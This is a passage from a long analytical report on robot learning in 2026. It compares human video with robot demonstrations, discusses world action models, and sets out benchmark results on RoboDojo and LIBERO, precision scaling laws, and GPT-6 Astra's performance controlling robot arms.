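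Variety mattered again. Two series of datasets grew from 100 hours to the same 5,000 hours. The first began with 62 tasks and added more as it grew, while the second covered all 2,288 tasks from the start. Success rose faster in the first series, which Ma and colleagues emphasise. Since both series ended with the same data, the first must have started with lower success. I take the simpler lesson that 100 hours spread over 2,288 tasks are more useful than 100 hours on 62.

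Results were much weaker when the robot had no demonstrations of the task. For this test, Ma and colleagues trained a second model on 14,618 hours of robot data and up to 45,938 hours of human video, then showed it a picture of the desired result. Across 20 physical tasks, adding the human video raised zero-shot success from 20.0% to 30.5%. Success at lifting a block fell from eight in ten attempts to three. No version plugged in a cable, opened a hardcover book, or opened a drawer and put something inside.

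### λ0 and whole-body movement

Video of hands leaves out much of what a humanoid robot has to do, such as walking to a table or bending to reach a low shelf. For *λ0*, people wore body trackers and a camera at the robot's head height while they cleaned, carried things and tidied up. The recordings total 500 hours and cover 827 kinds of task.

Software then painted out the people's forearms and drew the robot's arms in their place. It also adjusted the recorded motion for the robot's height and proportions, replayed it through the robot's balance controller, and corrected the commands until the robot's hands were close to where the person's had been. In a check on 50 tasks, the average position error fell from 17.0 centimetres to 3.8. An error of that size may be acceptable for carrying a box, but it would be far too large for plugging in a cable.

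After also training on robot demonstrations, a Unitree G1 humanoid completed 25 of 40 attempts at throwing away a bottle, storing toys, moving a box and placing a chair. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 completed 16. The researchers then removed one kind of human data at a time and kept the robot demonstrations the same.

| Human data used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Hand video only | 22.5% |
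| Whole-body recordings only | 50% |
| Both | 62.5% |

The whole-body recordings contributed far more than the hand video, which came from seven public datasets. Average task progress rose with every increase in whole-body data, from 60% with none to 80% with all 500 hours. This may be because only these recordings showed walking and bending, or because they were uniform, with one type of camera, a consistent viewpoint and movements converted to one robot. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but if the second is right, the case for collecting robot data uniformly would also apply to human data.

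### How world action models work

The Open-HumanWAM models are world action models, which predict future video and robot movements together. A world action model starts from a video generator, whereas a vision-language-action model usually starts from a model of still images and text. The video generator has already learned something about how a cup tips or a cloth folds, because it needs this to generate the next frame.

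Suppose the robot has to put a mug on a shelf. Given the camera image $o$ and the instruction $\ell$, one common design first predicts a short stretch of video $v$, in which the gripper closes on the mug and lifts it. It then predicts the movements $a$ that would make that video come true:

$$p(v, a \mid o, \ell) = p(v \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid v, o, \ell)$$

The robot carries out part of the plan, checks its cameras and predicts again. The first factor on the right can be trained on any relevant video, including video of people, because it involves no robot movements. Only the second requires recorded robot movements, so these models could in principle need much less robot data.

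Predicting the video seems to help the robot act. Ma and colleagues trained one model that could work with or without this step. Turning the step on raised its success rate from 73% to 82% in familiar scenes and from 48% to 57% against new backgrounds. Generating video takes time, but *mimic-video* (2025) avoids most of the work by passing the video model's internal representation to the part that chooses movements, without generating finished frames.

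NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* goes too far in arguing that these models can learn from varied interactions that would be wasted on a vision-language-action model, since π0.7 and EgoScale's model both learned from very varied data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) makes a stronger argument with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model. In tests on real robots, DreamZero generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models. Ten to twenty minutes of video from people or other robots, with no record of the movements, improved its performance on unseen tasks by a relative 42%.

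Video without hand-movement data has been less useful for pretraining. When Ma and colleagues pretrained on 1,000 hours of video alone, the robot later succeeded 13% of the time against new backgrounds. Adding estimated hand movements for half the video raised this to 35%. *Ego4WAM* (2026), however, found that training on video alone helped when it was followed by training on video with movements, and warns that reliable hand tracking becomes expensive as collections grow. Unlabelled video can apparently supplement labelled recordings, but it is a poor replacement for them.

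### Dream-1 and Praxis-1

Some of DreamZero's creators founded Dream Labs and released Dream-1 in October 2026. DreamZero had needed 30 minutes of data from a new robot, but Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) reports that Dream-1 can control many two-armed robots without any data from them, including the PR2, an 18-year-old research robot. The company's clips show it folding a shirt, hanging a mug on a hook and putting an egg into the empty space in a carton.

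*机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Dream-1 outputs where the grippers should go and how far they should open, and leaves the joint angles to each robot's own software. This lets one model work on so many arms. But because the model doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, an elbow may hit an obstacle or a joint may reach its limit even when the gripper's target is sensible.

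Dream-1 averaged 59% per task in the company's evaluation. It doesn't cover robots that walk or drive, or hands with fingers. Customers whose robots do badly can send in a few demonstrations and get a customised model, so zero-shot control is often only a starting point. Even so, a model that does anything useful on an unfamiliar robot makes it less likely that every new robot will need its own large dataset.

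In November, Runway, a company known for generating video, released Praxis-1 for anyone to download. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) argues that it is impractical to collect enough robot data to cover the odd situations that arise in homes, whereas video is "effectively limitless". The model has 27 billion parameters and predicts video and movements together, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026).

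Runway promises less than Dream Labs does for unfamiliar robots. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* says that learning from video gives the model a "head start" on a new robot, but that it then needs further training on data from that hardware. Before that training, the model has general knowledge of how objects behave and tasks unfold. In one clip, a robot follows an instruction to put a tennis ball in a box, but a single clip can't show how often it would fail.

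### Force and touch

None of this video records how hard anyone pressed. Predicting future frames doesn't solve the problem, because a light grip and a firm one can look nearly the same until the object slips.

EgoScale is the best evidence that robots can often work around the missing touch data. Pretraining on video of human hands improved performance on tasks that depend on contact, such as separating one card from a deck and pushing a syringe's plunger. Finger movements seem to carry some of the missing information. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained on wrist movements alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early.

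The robot demonstrations may supply much of the rest. EgoScale's robot hands receive target joint angles. If an operator commands the fingers to close a little further than the object allows, the motors press on it, and the recording includes that command. A policy can then learn to squeeze without measuring force. 1X's *From Video to Action* offers a hardware solution, a humanoid whose friction, inertia and contact with objects are designed to resemble a person's.

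These results don't refute the doubt about touch, because the robots still failed at some of the tasks where touch should matter most. With a single robot demonstration, EgoScale's robot sometimes lost its hold on the bottle after removing the cap. Open-HumanWAM's robot never plugged in a cable, though the cause could be poor positioning rather than a lack of touch. Video seems to be enough to learn roughly what hands should do, but fine contact still seems to depend on robot practice, and perhaps on sensors too.

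### What success would mean for the original claim

If human video keeps improving robot models, believers in scale will have been right about the most important point. Increasing the amount and variety of data brought steady gains from 100 to 50,000 hours, a wider range than a decade of robot data collection had covered. By August 2026, Dyna Robotics had trained on a million hours and, as Ma and colleagues report, found a similar scaling law for predicting robot movements.

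The strong claim, that robot demonstrations alone will suffice, would look weaker. A laboratory with money for 5,000 more hours of pretraining data would apparently do better to film people than to record demonstrations at identical teleoperation stations. Uniform robot data would still help match human movements to a particular robot, but EgoScale used four hours of it for that.

The weak claim is more plausible if "demonstrations" includes people doing tasks with their own hands. Human video worked best when it came with a record of movement, which makes it more like a cheap, noisy demonstration than an ordinary web video. Demonstrations in this broader sense could be the main thing robots still need, even if most of them don't involve a robot.

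It is too early to stop collecting robot data, though. In Ma and colleagues' simulated zero-shot tests, increasing the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised success from 2.8% to 11.5%. Adding nearly 46,000 hours of human video raised it only to 13.9%. Human video helped much more when the robots also had demonstrations of the task at hand.

The proportion of human video to robot data also matters. Levine warned that a capable model might learn separate behaviour for substitute data and for the real robot. On the physical robot, the first 15,901 hours of human video raised success on difficult tasks from 8% to 18%. Nearly tripling the human video, to about three-quarters of the training examples, raised it only to 19%. When Ma and colleagues made robot recordings half of each training batch, success on difficult tasks rose from 19% to 27%, but success on easy ones fell from 42% to 31%.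 Nobody yet has a rule for how much robot data a given amount of human video can replace.

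## Mid-2026: how robot-trained models do on shared tests

The success rates that robot companies published in 2026 came mostly from tasks, rooms and robots they had chosen themselves. GEN-1's 99% success rate, for instance, covers three jobs. A shared test gives every model the same tasks and demonstrations, so it is a better guide to how broad a model's skill is. In September, the best policy trained on robot data completed about one attempt in five on RoboDojo, a demanding shared test that appeared in July 2026.

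### RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, grouped by which of five abilities they test. Twelve tasks measure generalisation. Half the attempts at these take place in the training scene, and half in scenes with new lighting, backgrounds and objects and up to 25 pieces of clutter. Eight tasks require precision, such as sliding tubes into narrow holes, and eight are long, such as sorting a tableful of objects. Six require memory. In one, a conveyor belt carries an object out of sight, and the robot has to pick a matching object from those that come later.

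The remaining eight tasks, which the benchmark calls Open, have no demonstrations of their own. The skills they need appear in demonstrations of other tasks, so the robot has to work out from a new instruction which skill to use and what to use it on.

Developers choose any pretrained model and post-train it on RoboDojo's 20.7 hours of data. The data consist of 100 demonstrations of each of the other 34 tasks and 100 recordings of simple picking and placing in varied scenes. The policy then attempts each task 50 times. It receives a success rate and a score out of 100 that gives partial credit for completed stages. The overall figure is the average across the five abilities, so each of the six memory tasks counts twice as much as each of the twelve generalisation tasks.

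Three people who steered the simulated arms through the same tasks succeeded 76% of the time. Each had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped build the dataset, so their success rate is a demanding standard, but it shows that the tasks are possible.

### The September standings

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings of 40 public robot policies on 10 September 2026. The table shows success rates in per cent for the top four and for π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that many laboratories use for comparison.

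| Policy | Overall | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM0.5 | 19.34 | 10.95 | 16.75 | 19.50 | 47.44 | 2.08 |
| GalaxeaVLA G0.5 | 14.88 | 12.83 | 20.42 | 32.25 | 7.33 | 1.58 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 13.93 | 17.00 | 18.83 | 23.67 | 6.56 | 3.58 |
| OpenWAM-α | 11.92 | 14.83 | 9.25 | 25.33 | 9.11 | 1.08 |
| π0.5 | 6.91 | 8.17 | 5.50 | 14.67 | 4.56 | 1.67 |
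| Human teleoperators | 76.03 | 87.83 | 64.00 | 74.25 | 74.33 | 79.75 |

Twenty-seven of the 40 policies succeeded less than 5% of the time. DM0.5 owes its first place to the memory tasks. Averaged over the other four abilities it succeeded 12% of the time, behind G0.5 at 17% and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 at 16%. (GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that Zhang and colleagues tested on the same tasks, came out ahead of all 40 with 22.48%.)

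The Open column is the most troubling for the hope that large robot datasets will produce general skill. The best of the 40 policies scored 4.42% there. In one Open task, the robot only has to pick up a named object from among several and lift it 10 centimetres, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 28 out of 100. G0.5 scored 26.5 on stacking blocks when it had demonstrations of the task, but 0.1 on an Open task in which an instruction specifies the stacking. DM0.5 scored 26.8 on sorting objects and 0.5 on sorting them by instruction. The robots could make the movements at least some of the time, but the policies rarely matched a new instruction to the right movements.

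That may partly reflect how developers prepare a policy for the test. After post-training on 34 fixed tasks, a policy can often infer the task from the scene, and it may stop using the instructions. The same model might follow instructions better before this training, but a customer who post-trains a model for a new job runs the same risk.

Policies were improving quickly even before general-purpose models arrived. The leader on 3 July had succeeded 8.80% of the time, less than half DM0.5's rate ten weeks later. New versions also did far better than their predecessors. Xiaomi's previous model stood at 4.18%, and DM0, the forerunner of DM0.5, at 0.05%. The standings don't include hours of pretraining data, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from larger datasets. Some of it may have come from better preparation. MolmoAct2 rose from 0.38% to 5.03% between July and September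 under the same name, and a model near the bottom of the table may be decent but badly set up.

### How 99% and 19% can both be true

The choice of tasks accounts for much of the difference. G0.5 averaged 20 across RoboDojo's tasks but 90 on its three best, which were putting bottles in a bin (96), picking out a matching mahjong tile (90) and building a tower (83). A company that demonstrated only those three tasks could truthfully report an average of 90.

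A robot that does one job can also be trained for that job alone. Most RoboDojo entries are single policies that have to learn all the tasks together, while Generalist AI trained GEN-1 for each job separately and added reinforcement learning. The company's robots then repeated the job in familiar surroundings. The amount of data differs little. RoboDojo has about 35 minutes of demonstrations per task, averaging 21 seconds each, and GEN-1 had roughly an hour of robot data per job. GEN-1 is not among the 40 policies tested on RoboDojo, so nobody knows how it would do there.

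Results on physical robots were just as poor as in simulation, so the low scores can't be mainly due to simulated pictures and contacts differing from the real ones in the pretraining data. Chen and colleagues also set up 18 real tasks on three types of two-armed robot, again with 100 demonstrations of each. Three evaluators scored every attempt without knowing which policy had made it. π0.5 did best of the ten policies tested, with a success rate of 12.8%, while human teleoperators succeeded every time. Results depended heavily on the task. On one type of robot, π0.5 stacked bowls in six attempts out of ten but never plugged in a charger. This July comparison did not include the policies that led in September, so the best real-world success rate would probably be higher now.

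### Moved objects and changed instructions

In RoboDojo's generalisation tasks, π0.5's score fell from 20.9 in the training scene to 5.8 when the scene changed. The score of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, the leader in July, fell from 22.0 to 1.6. Researchers had found the same weakness on LIBERO, the usual simulated test for vision-language-action models, where leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

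*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a version of LIBERO that changes one thing at a time, such as the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. Models that had scored above 90% on the original almost always failed when the objects were moved or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts, while OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero.

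*RageVLA* (2026) points out that OpenVLA scores 0.52 out of 1 overall on LIBERO-PRO although it solves none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks. An average can hide these failures because it also includes tests that a robot can pass by repeating a memorised path, such as when a bowl changes colour but stays in the same place.

Good results with reworded instructions can be just as misleading, because a policy that ignores its instructions will cope well with paraphrases. When *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) replaced the target named in the instruction, the models kept doing the original task. π0.5 does seem to use the instruction, since its score fell by 10.4 percentage points when the wording changed, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Two versions of another model lost more than 56 points.

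*What Matters* (2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, attributes these failures to shortcuts, meaning that the policy has learned to recognise the layout and replay a path without connecting its movements to the object. Drift, the classical explanation of why imitation fails, doesn't fit because these policies go wrong from the first moment, before any error can build up. The survey argues that recording more of the situations a policy reaches can treat drift, but that shortcuts require a different training objective or a different kind of model.

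The diagnosis is persuasive, but the remedy is too narrow. Replaying one path is a good strategy for behavioural cloning only if the demonstrations keep the object in nearly the same place. If the object's position varies between demonstrations, a replayed path no longer matches them, and training penalises it. Lin and colleagues used ordinary imitation on demonstrations recorded in 32 places, and their policies worked in new rooms with new objects, which more recordings of the same layout would not have achieved.

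Model design matters too. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares models trained only on standard LIBERO scenes and then tested on the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. OpenVLA succeeded 15.6% of the time, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version that outputs its movements differently, succeeded 69.6% of the time. The later version raised the success rate from 0.8% to 56.4% when the camera was moved, but only from 3.5% to 31.9% when the arm started in a different position. RageVLA gives the policy the positions of the objects as numbers. It has only 0.21 billion parameters but coped with displaced objects much better than π0.5, which fits the engineers' argument that robots needn't learn geometry from examples.

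Yet robustness on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *What Matters* reports that OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1% on the standard LIBERO test, but the same model ranks last of the 40 policies on RoboDojo, with a success rate of 0.02%.

### RoboArena

Fixed tasks encourage developers to tune their models to them. To avoid this, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) proposed in *RoboArena* that people in many places test policies on real robots without a fixed set of tasks or scenes. Each volunteer compares a pair of policies, and many comparisons together produce a ranking, much as chess games do. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this method suits robotics because it needs fewer expensive physical trials.

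A policy can win most of its comparisons and still fail at most tasks if its rivals fail more often, because the ranking shows only which policies people prefer. The tests are also narrower than the open format suggests. Paxton notes in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that RoboArena uses a single Franka arm and that most of the tasks are picking and placing. Some teams volunteered as evaluators but left many of their assigned comparisons unfinished. The organisers now mark models that have too few results for a confident rating.

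When Paxton wrote, DreamZero was near the top of RoboArena, and a model from the Chinese company Spirit was competing for first place, though based on few results. On RoboDojo, Spirit v1.5 succeeded 0.14% of the time. The two Spirit entries may differ somewhat, but the contrast suggests that skill at picking and placing with one arm is a poor predictor of skill at two-armed work. Paxton compared three leaderboards and found that no model led all three.

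He noticed that π0.5 stayed near the top for much longer than old language models do, and attributes this partly to the tens of thousands of hours of good robot data it was trained on. This is only weak evidence that large datasets help, because π0.5 also differs from its rivals in design, and by September seven other public policies had higher scores on RoboDojo.

### How much data a tighter fit needs

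In the year to August 2026, precision improved more slowly than other abilities. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from several benchmarks, found no measurable progress on precision tasks. Over the same year, the share of all tasks that the best policy completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25%. Precision improved rapidly over the next three months, as general-purpose models rose to the top of the rankings.

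Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, offer a possible reason why policies trained on demonstrations had made so little progress. They simulated one robot arm doing three tasks: pushing a square peg into a hole, stacking slender blocks and rolling a ball into a target. They set each task's difficulty by changing a single length, such as the gap between peg and hole, which they varied from 10 millimetres down to 4. For each setting they trained policies by behavioural cloning on different numbers of demonstrations, such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000, for a total of more than 100 training runs.

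At any one gap, the failure rate fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. If $S$ is the success rate and $N$ the number of demonstrations,

$$1 - S = kN^{-\alpha}$$

where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted for that gap. The exponent $\alpha$ shrank as the gap did. Halving the failures takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many demonstrations, which gives these figures for the peg.

| Gap between peg and hole | $\alpha$ | Demonstrations needed to halve failures |
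|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 2.6 times as many |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 3.3 times |
| 6 mm | 0.49 | 4.1 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 38 times |

Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% means cutting failures to a tenth. With a tolerance of 10 millimetres, that would take about 24 times as many demonstrations, and with 4 millimetres, well over 100,000 times as many. The second figure is far beyond anything Xu and colleagues tested, but it shows how difficult precise work is. Factory assembly often requires tolerances of less than a millimetre.

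They then asked how many demonstrations a fixed success rate requires as the gap $P$ narrows. The results fitted

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

with $m$ and $n$ fitted for each target success rate. The constant $c$ is a limit. As the gap approaches it, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the number of demonstrations. For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 millimetres. The formula implies that tightening the gap from 4 to 3 millimetres multiplies the data by nearly the square of the factor for the whole step from 10 to 4. If the first step took 100 times as many demonstrations, the extra millimetre would take more than 8,000 times as many again.

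Better equipment and cleaner demonstrations lowered the limit, $c$, which more data could not do. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, $c$ rose to 3.85 millimetres. Xu and colleagues first generated demonstrations with a cautious program that made two small corrections at the mouth of the hole. When they switched to a program that went straight in, and kept only its successes, $c$ fell to 1.27. The direct program failed about half the time at a 5-millimetre gap, but its recordings were easier to learn from because the cautious program's corrections had paired similar images with different movements. Reducing the variety of the scenes brought $c$ down to 1.00, so the variety that helps a robot in new places can also make it less accurate.

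All of these results come from simulation, with a separate policy for each setting and no broad pretraining on robot data. A model pretrained on 100,000 hours might have a lower limit, but the study didn't test one. DM0.5 is somewhat encouraging, since it put RoboDojo's tubes into their holes in 59% of attempts after 100 demonstrations. But none of the four leading policies scored more than 4 out of 100 on plugging in a charger. Reinforcement learning or a touch sensor might also help, as the sensor did for Fu's robot, which plugged in every USB connector.

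### What 99% means over a working day

A success rate for one step looks worse once a robot has to string steps together. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the failures are independent, a chore of 20 steps succeeds

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

or about 82% of the time. To complete the whole chore 99% of the time, the robot could fail at only one step in 2,000.

If 99% is the success rate for the whole task, the robot fails about one job in 100. A household robot doing 20 jobs a day would fail roughly every five days, which might be fine for folding towels but unacceptable for carrying hot soup.

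In a workplace, the success rate determines how many robots one person can look after. If a job takes a minute and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure, a robot with an 80% success rate fails 12 times an hour and needs an hour of help, so it saves no labour. At 99%, it needs three minutes of help an hour, and one person could in principle look after 20 robots.

Being able to retry failed steps helps greatly. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 steps. If it notices every failure and gets one more try with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chance of completing all 20 rises to 82%. This works only when the failure does no damage and the robot notices it, and many of the policies on RoboDojo didn't notice. In a task that involves handing a key from one arm to the other and inserting it, they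 often fumbled the handover and then carried on with the insertion.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Vedder thinks more imitation won't fix this kind of behaviour. A policy trained only on demonstrations gets no data on the effects of its own movements, so it can learn to rely on something that usually accompanies success but doesn't cause it. For example, if the mug were on the left in every demonstration, a policy could match them all by always reaching left. If it then practised with the mug in different places and was rewarded only for lifting it, always reaching left would no longer reliably earn the reward.

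Vedder proposes building a simulation of a real scene in a conventional physics simulator, letting the robot practise there, and moving the improved policy back to the physical robot. The robot still has to learn by imitation first, so that it has some successes to learn from. A policy that succeeds 2% of the time would succeed about 200 times in 10,000 attempts. At a minute each, those attempts would take a physical robot about a week of nonstop work, but many copies of a simulator can run them in parallel.

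The overall record on practice supports him. Google's QT-Opt raised its grasping success rate from 87% to 96% after comparatively few attempts by its newest policy, and GEN-1's training included reinforcement learning. Practice in simulation has so far worked best for walking. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) reports that the robot company Figure collected what it described as years of simulated experience in a few hours, and that its real robot then walked without any adjustment.

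Lee adds that the method has worked less well for many other tasks. Handling objects is harder than walking because of the friction and contact that Goldberg described. Lorica notes that building a simulation that captures the properties that success depends on takes a lot of labour. AI coding agents are starting to do that work. O'Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, thinks they could make it much cheaper to get a new skill started, but warns that a policy will adapt to the simulator's assumptions and then have to cope with real friction, loose gears and noisy sensors.

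The most useful comparison comes from Google's waste-sorting robots, where practice on real robots added 17 percentage points to what simulation alone had achieved. Zhang and Anwar also argue for real-robot practice at this later stage in *From Generalists to Specialists*. Vedder's case that something must follow imitation therefore looks strong, but his confidence that simulation will be enough seems premature. A robot could do most of its practice in simulation and finish on real objects, as Google's did.

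### Paid work

Commercial use is a harder test than any benchmark because, as Lorica says, a robot has to work quickly and reliably and can't rely on a carefully selected demonstration. Most of the paid jobs that robots with learned skills do are narrow. Goldberg's machines sort parcels, with people nearby to help, and Almond's robot smooths one kind of part. So a robot can be worth paying for long before it has general skill, provided its surroundings stay much the same and somebody can step in.

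According to an essay in McCormick's newsletter *Not Boring*, automation will spread in this way, as robots gradually handle a wider range of objects, places and tasks. Makers of aircraft and self-driving cars formally define the conditions in which a system may operate, and widen them as it improves. On this view, a robot that goes from handling parcels to handling groceries has made real progress, even if it would fail in a kitchen.

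There is little public evidence on whether large robot datasets are widening the range of paid jobs robots can do. A customer list doesn't show how often people have to intervene. Three figures would settle the question: how many tasks a robot completes per hour, how often someone has to intervene, and how many hours of new data collection and engineering each additional kind of job required.

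## September to December 2026: general-purpose AI models control robot arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, on 3 September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, promoted it for computer use, coding, science and office work. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. According to Williams, the painting was very good by the fifth attempt. Astra then beat all 40 public policies on RoboDojo. If it learned to do this from text, pictures and computer work, controlling robots may take much less robot data than most people in the 2025 debate assumed.

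Earlier general-purpose models had been far weaker. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic in July, tested several language models on steering a simulated arm through kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The newer models were better at reaching and grasping the right object, but even the best completed only 5.5% of the tasks.

Some results on physical robots already looked better. Robocurve, a start-up that builds open-source tools for testing robots, reported on its Y Combinator page that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could do simple tasks with real arms and sometimes beat MolmoAct2, a model trained on robot data. Robocurve later tested Astra on real arms too. Zhang and colleagues call Astra's early real-robot results strong, but note that they came from small sets of tasks that the testers put together themselves.

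### How a language model steers an arm

Zhang and colleagues connected Astra to RoboDojo's two simulated arms with no robot policy in between. At each turn, the model receives pictures from a head camera and a camera on each wrist, along with the position, angle and opening of each gripper. It then outputs a target for one or both grippers. For example, it might set the right gripper's target height to 0.9 metres and leave everything else unchanged.

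Ordinary software then calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there, a step called inverse kinematics, and plans a path for the arm. If the target is out of reach, the arm stays still and the model gets an error message. Otherwise the arm moves, and the model gets new pictures and the gripper's final distance from the target. The model can take up to 100 turns.

The software handles geometry but has no command for picking something up. Astra also gets no depth measurements or object positions, so it has to judge from flat pictures where a mug is and when to close the gripper. Like Astra, RT-2 wrote its movements as numbers, but Google had trained it on robot demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra no demonstrations in the main test and didn't change its parameters.

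Astra's notes on each move show it correcting itself. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the signs of the coordinates without explaining the change. On its fifth turn, Astra noted that a wrist camera showed the near edge of the table, "so the forward/back estimate was reversed", and on its nineteenth it lifted the scissors it had to pick up. The tool's description listed the reversed limits, which may have given Astra a clue. Astra succeeded in four of eight scenes, all of which it had solved with the normal coordinates.

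### Astra's results on RoboDojo

Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.48%. The table compares its success rates (in per cent) with those of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and with the best result among the 40 policies in each column.

| | Overall | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.48 | 30.50 | 4.00 | 8.25 | 38.67 | 31.00 |
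| Best of the 40 policies | 19.34 | 17.00 | 20.42 | 32.25 | 47.44 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 2.75 |

Astra did about seven times as well as the best policy on the Open tasks, which come with no demonstrations. When the instruction named an object to pick up, Astra lifted the right one in 42 of 50 attempts. It also pushed a T-shaped block into place 60% of the time, while none of the 40 policies reached 1%.

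But Astra never got the tubes into their holes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. Astra built a tower in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for G0.5. In one attempt, it knocked over the blocks it had already stacked while reaching for the next. In a task based on mahjong, the robot has to pick the tile that matches an opponent's. Astra could identify the right tile but failed all 50 attempts, while G0.5 succeeded in 90%.

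Astra's overall lead depends on the Open tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would have averaged about 24% and Astra about 20%.

The comparison was also uneven because Astra received a written description of every task and of how RoboDojo awards partial credit, and the robot policies didn't. But the policies' developers could train them on 100 demonstrations of most tasks. The descriptions can't be the main reason for Astra's success, because GPT-5.5 received the same text and used the same controls without matching it. DeepSeek-Flash, another language model, succeeded 1.92% of the time in a shorter test. The descriptions may still account for part of Astra's three-point lead over DM0.5.

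Showing Astra how to do a task didn't help. On 34 of the tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave it one successful demonstration with the objects arranged differently. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration included pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when the demonstration was a written account. One possible reason is that Astra could already work out what to do in most of the tasks but failed to carry it out. Another is that it copied positions that were wrong for the new scene.

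### How much depended on the software

Some of Astra's clumsiness came from the software between the model and the arm. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) started with Zhang and colleagues' setup, changed one part at a time, and tested each version on a fixed set of 111 attempts covering all 42 tasks.

The path planner occasionally produced a wild movement, and the original software let it finish before sending Astra new pictures. Wang and colleagues stopped every movement after about 0.8 seconds and sent new pictures then. They also let Astra keep all the pictures from an attempt, instead of only those from the last two turns. Together, these changes raised Astra's score, which includes partial credit, from 29.7 to 38.0.

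Astra also had trouble judging distance. When Wang and colleagues added depth images from the simulator, the number of times the gripper closed on nothing fell from 41 to 16 over 42 attempts. Another program's depth estimates from the ordinary pictures also helped, although they could be wrong by tens of centimetres. In the final version, Astra could also write code to calculate an object's position from the pictures. It scored 50.3 and succeeded 43% of the time. Its precision score rose from 12.7 to 29.1, about level with the best robot-trained policy in September.

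Wang and colleagues used no robot policy or task-specific training. Their result suggests that the 22.48% figure does not measure the model alone and that the 4% on precision is not a fixed limit.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a much higher success rate on RoboDojo, 81.9%, under much easier conditions. Astra could use the training demonstrations beforehand to write notes and programs for itself, and the robot could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it often detected a failed grasp and tried again. RoboDojo's human teleoperators succeeded 76% of the time, but Astra's extra steps make the two figures hard to compare. A real robot often can't keep trying, because a failed attempt may do damage, such as breaking a glass.

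In this setup, the model could consult robot demonstrations as reference material, without any change to its parameters. On a separate test with a humanoid, the demonstrations raised Astra's success rate from 71% to 91%. But they helped less when the test differed from the recorded tasks, and Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit from giving Astra a demonstration. A large robot dataset might be useful to a general-purpose model that was never trained on it, but the evidence so far is mixed.

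### Combining Astra with a robot policy

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by engineers at the robot company Galbot, tested whether adding a policy trained on robot data, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, would improve on Astra alone. In the combined system, π0.5 proposes a short sequence of movements. Astra looks at the scene and either lets the robot carry out the beginning of that sequence or replaces it with a small correction of its own.

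The table gives success rates in three simulated benchmarks. The household tasks come in three groups, depending on whether π0.5 had trained on them.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, two arms | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Placing and stacking with one arm | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Household, single steps π0.5 had practised | 52% | 28% | 52% |
| Household, longer jobs π0.5 had practised | 12% | 16% | 28% |
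| Household, longer jobs new to π0.5 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

On RoboDojo, Astra and π0.5 together did much better than Astra alone, and π0.5 produced 86% of the robot's movements. This version of π0.5 had been trained on demonstrations of the RoboDojo tasks, and it supplied learned motions for tasks like folding clothes. Astra took over when the robot was reaching for the wrong object or had missed its grasp.

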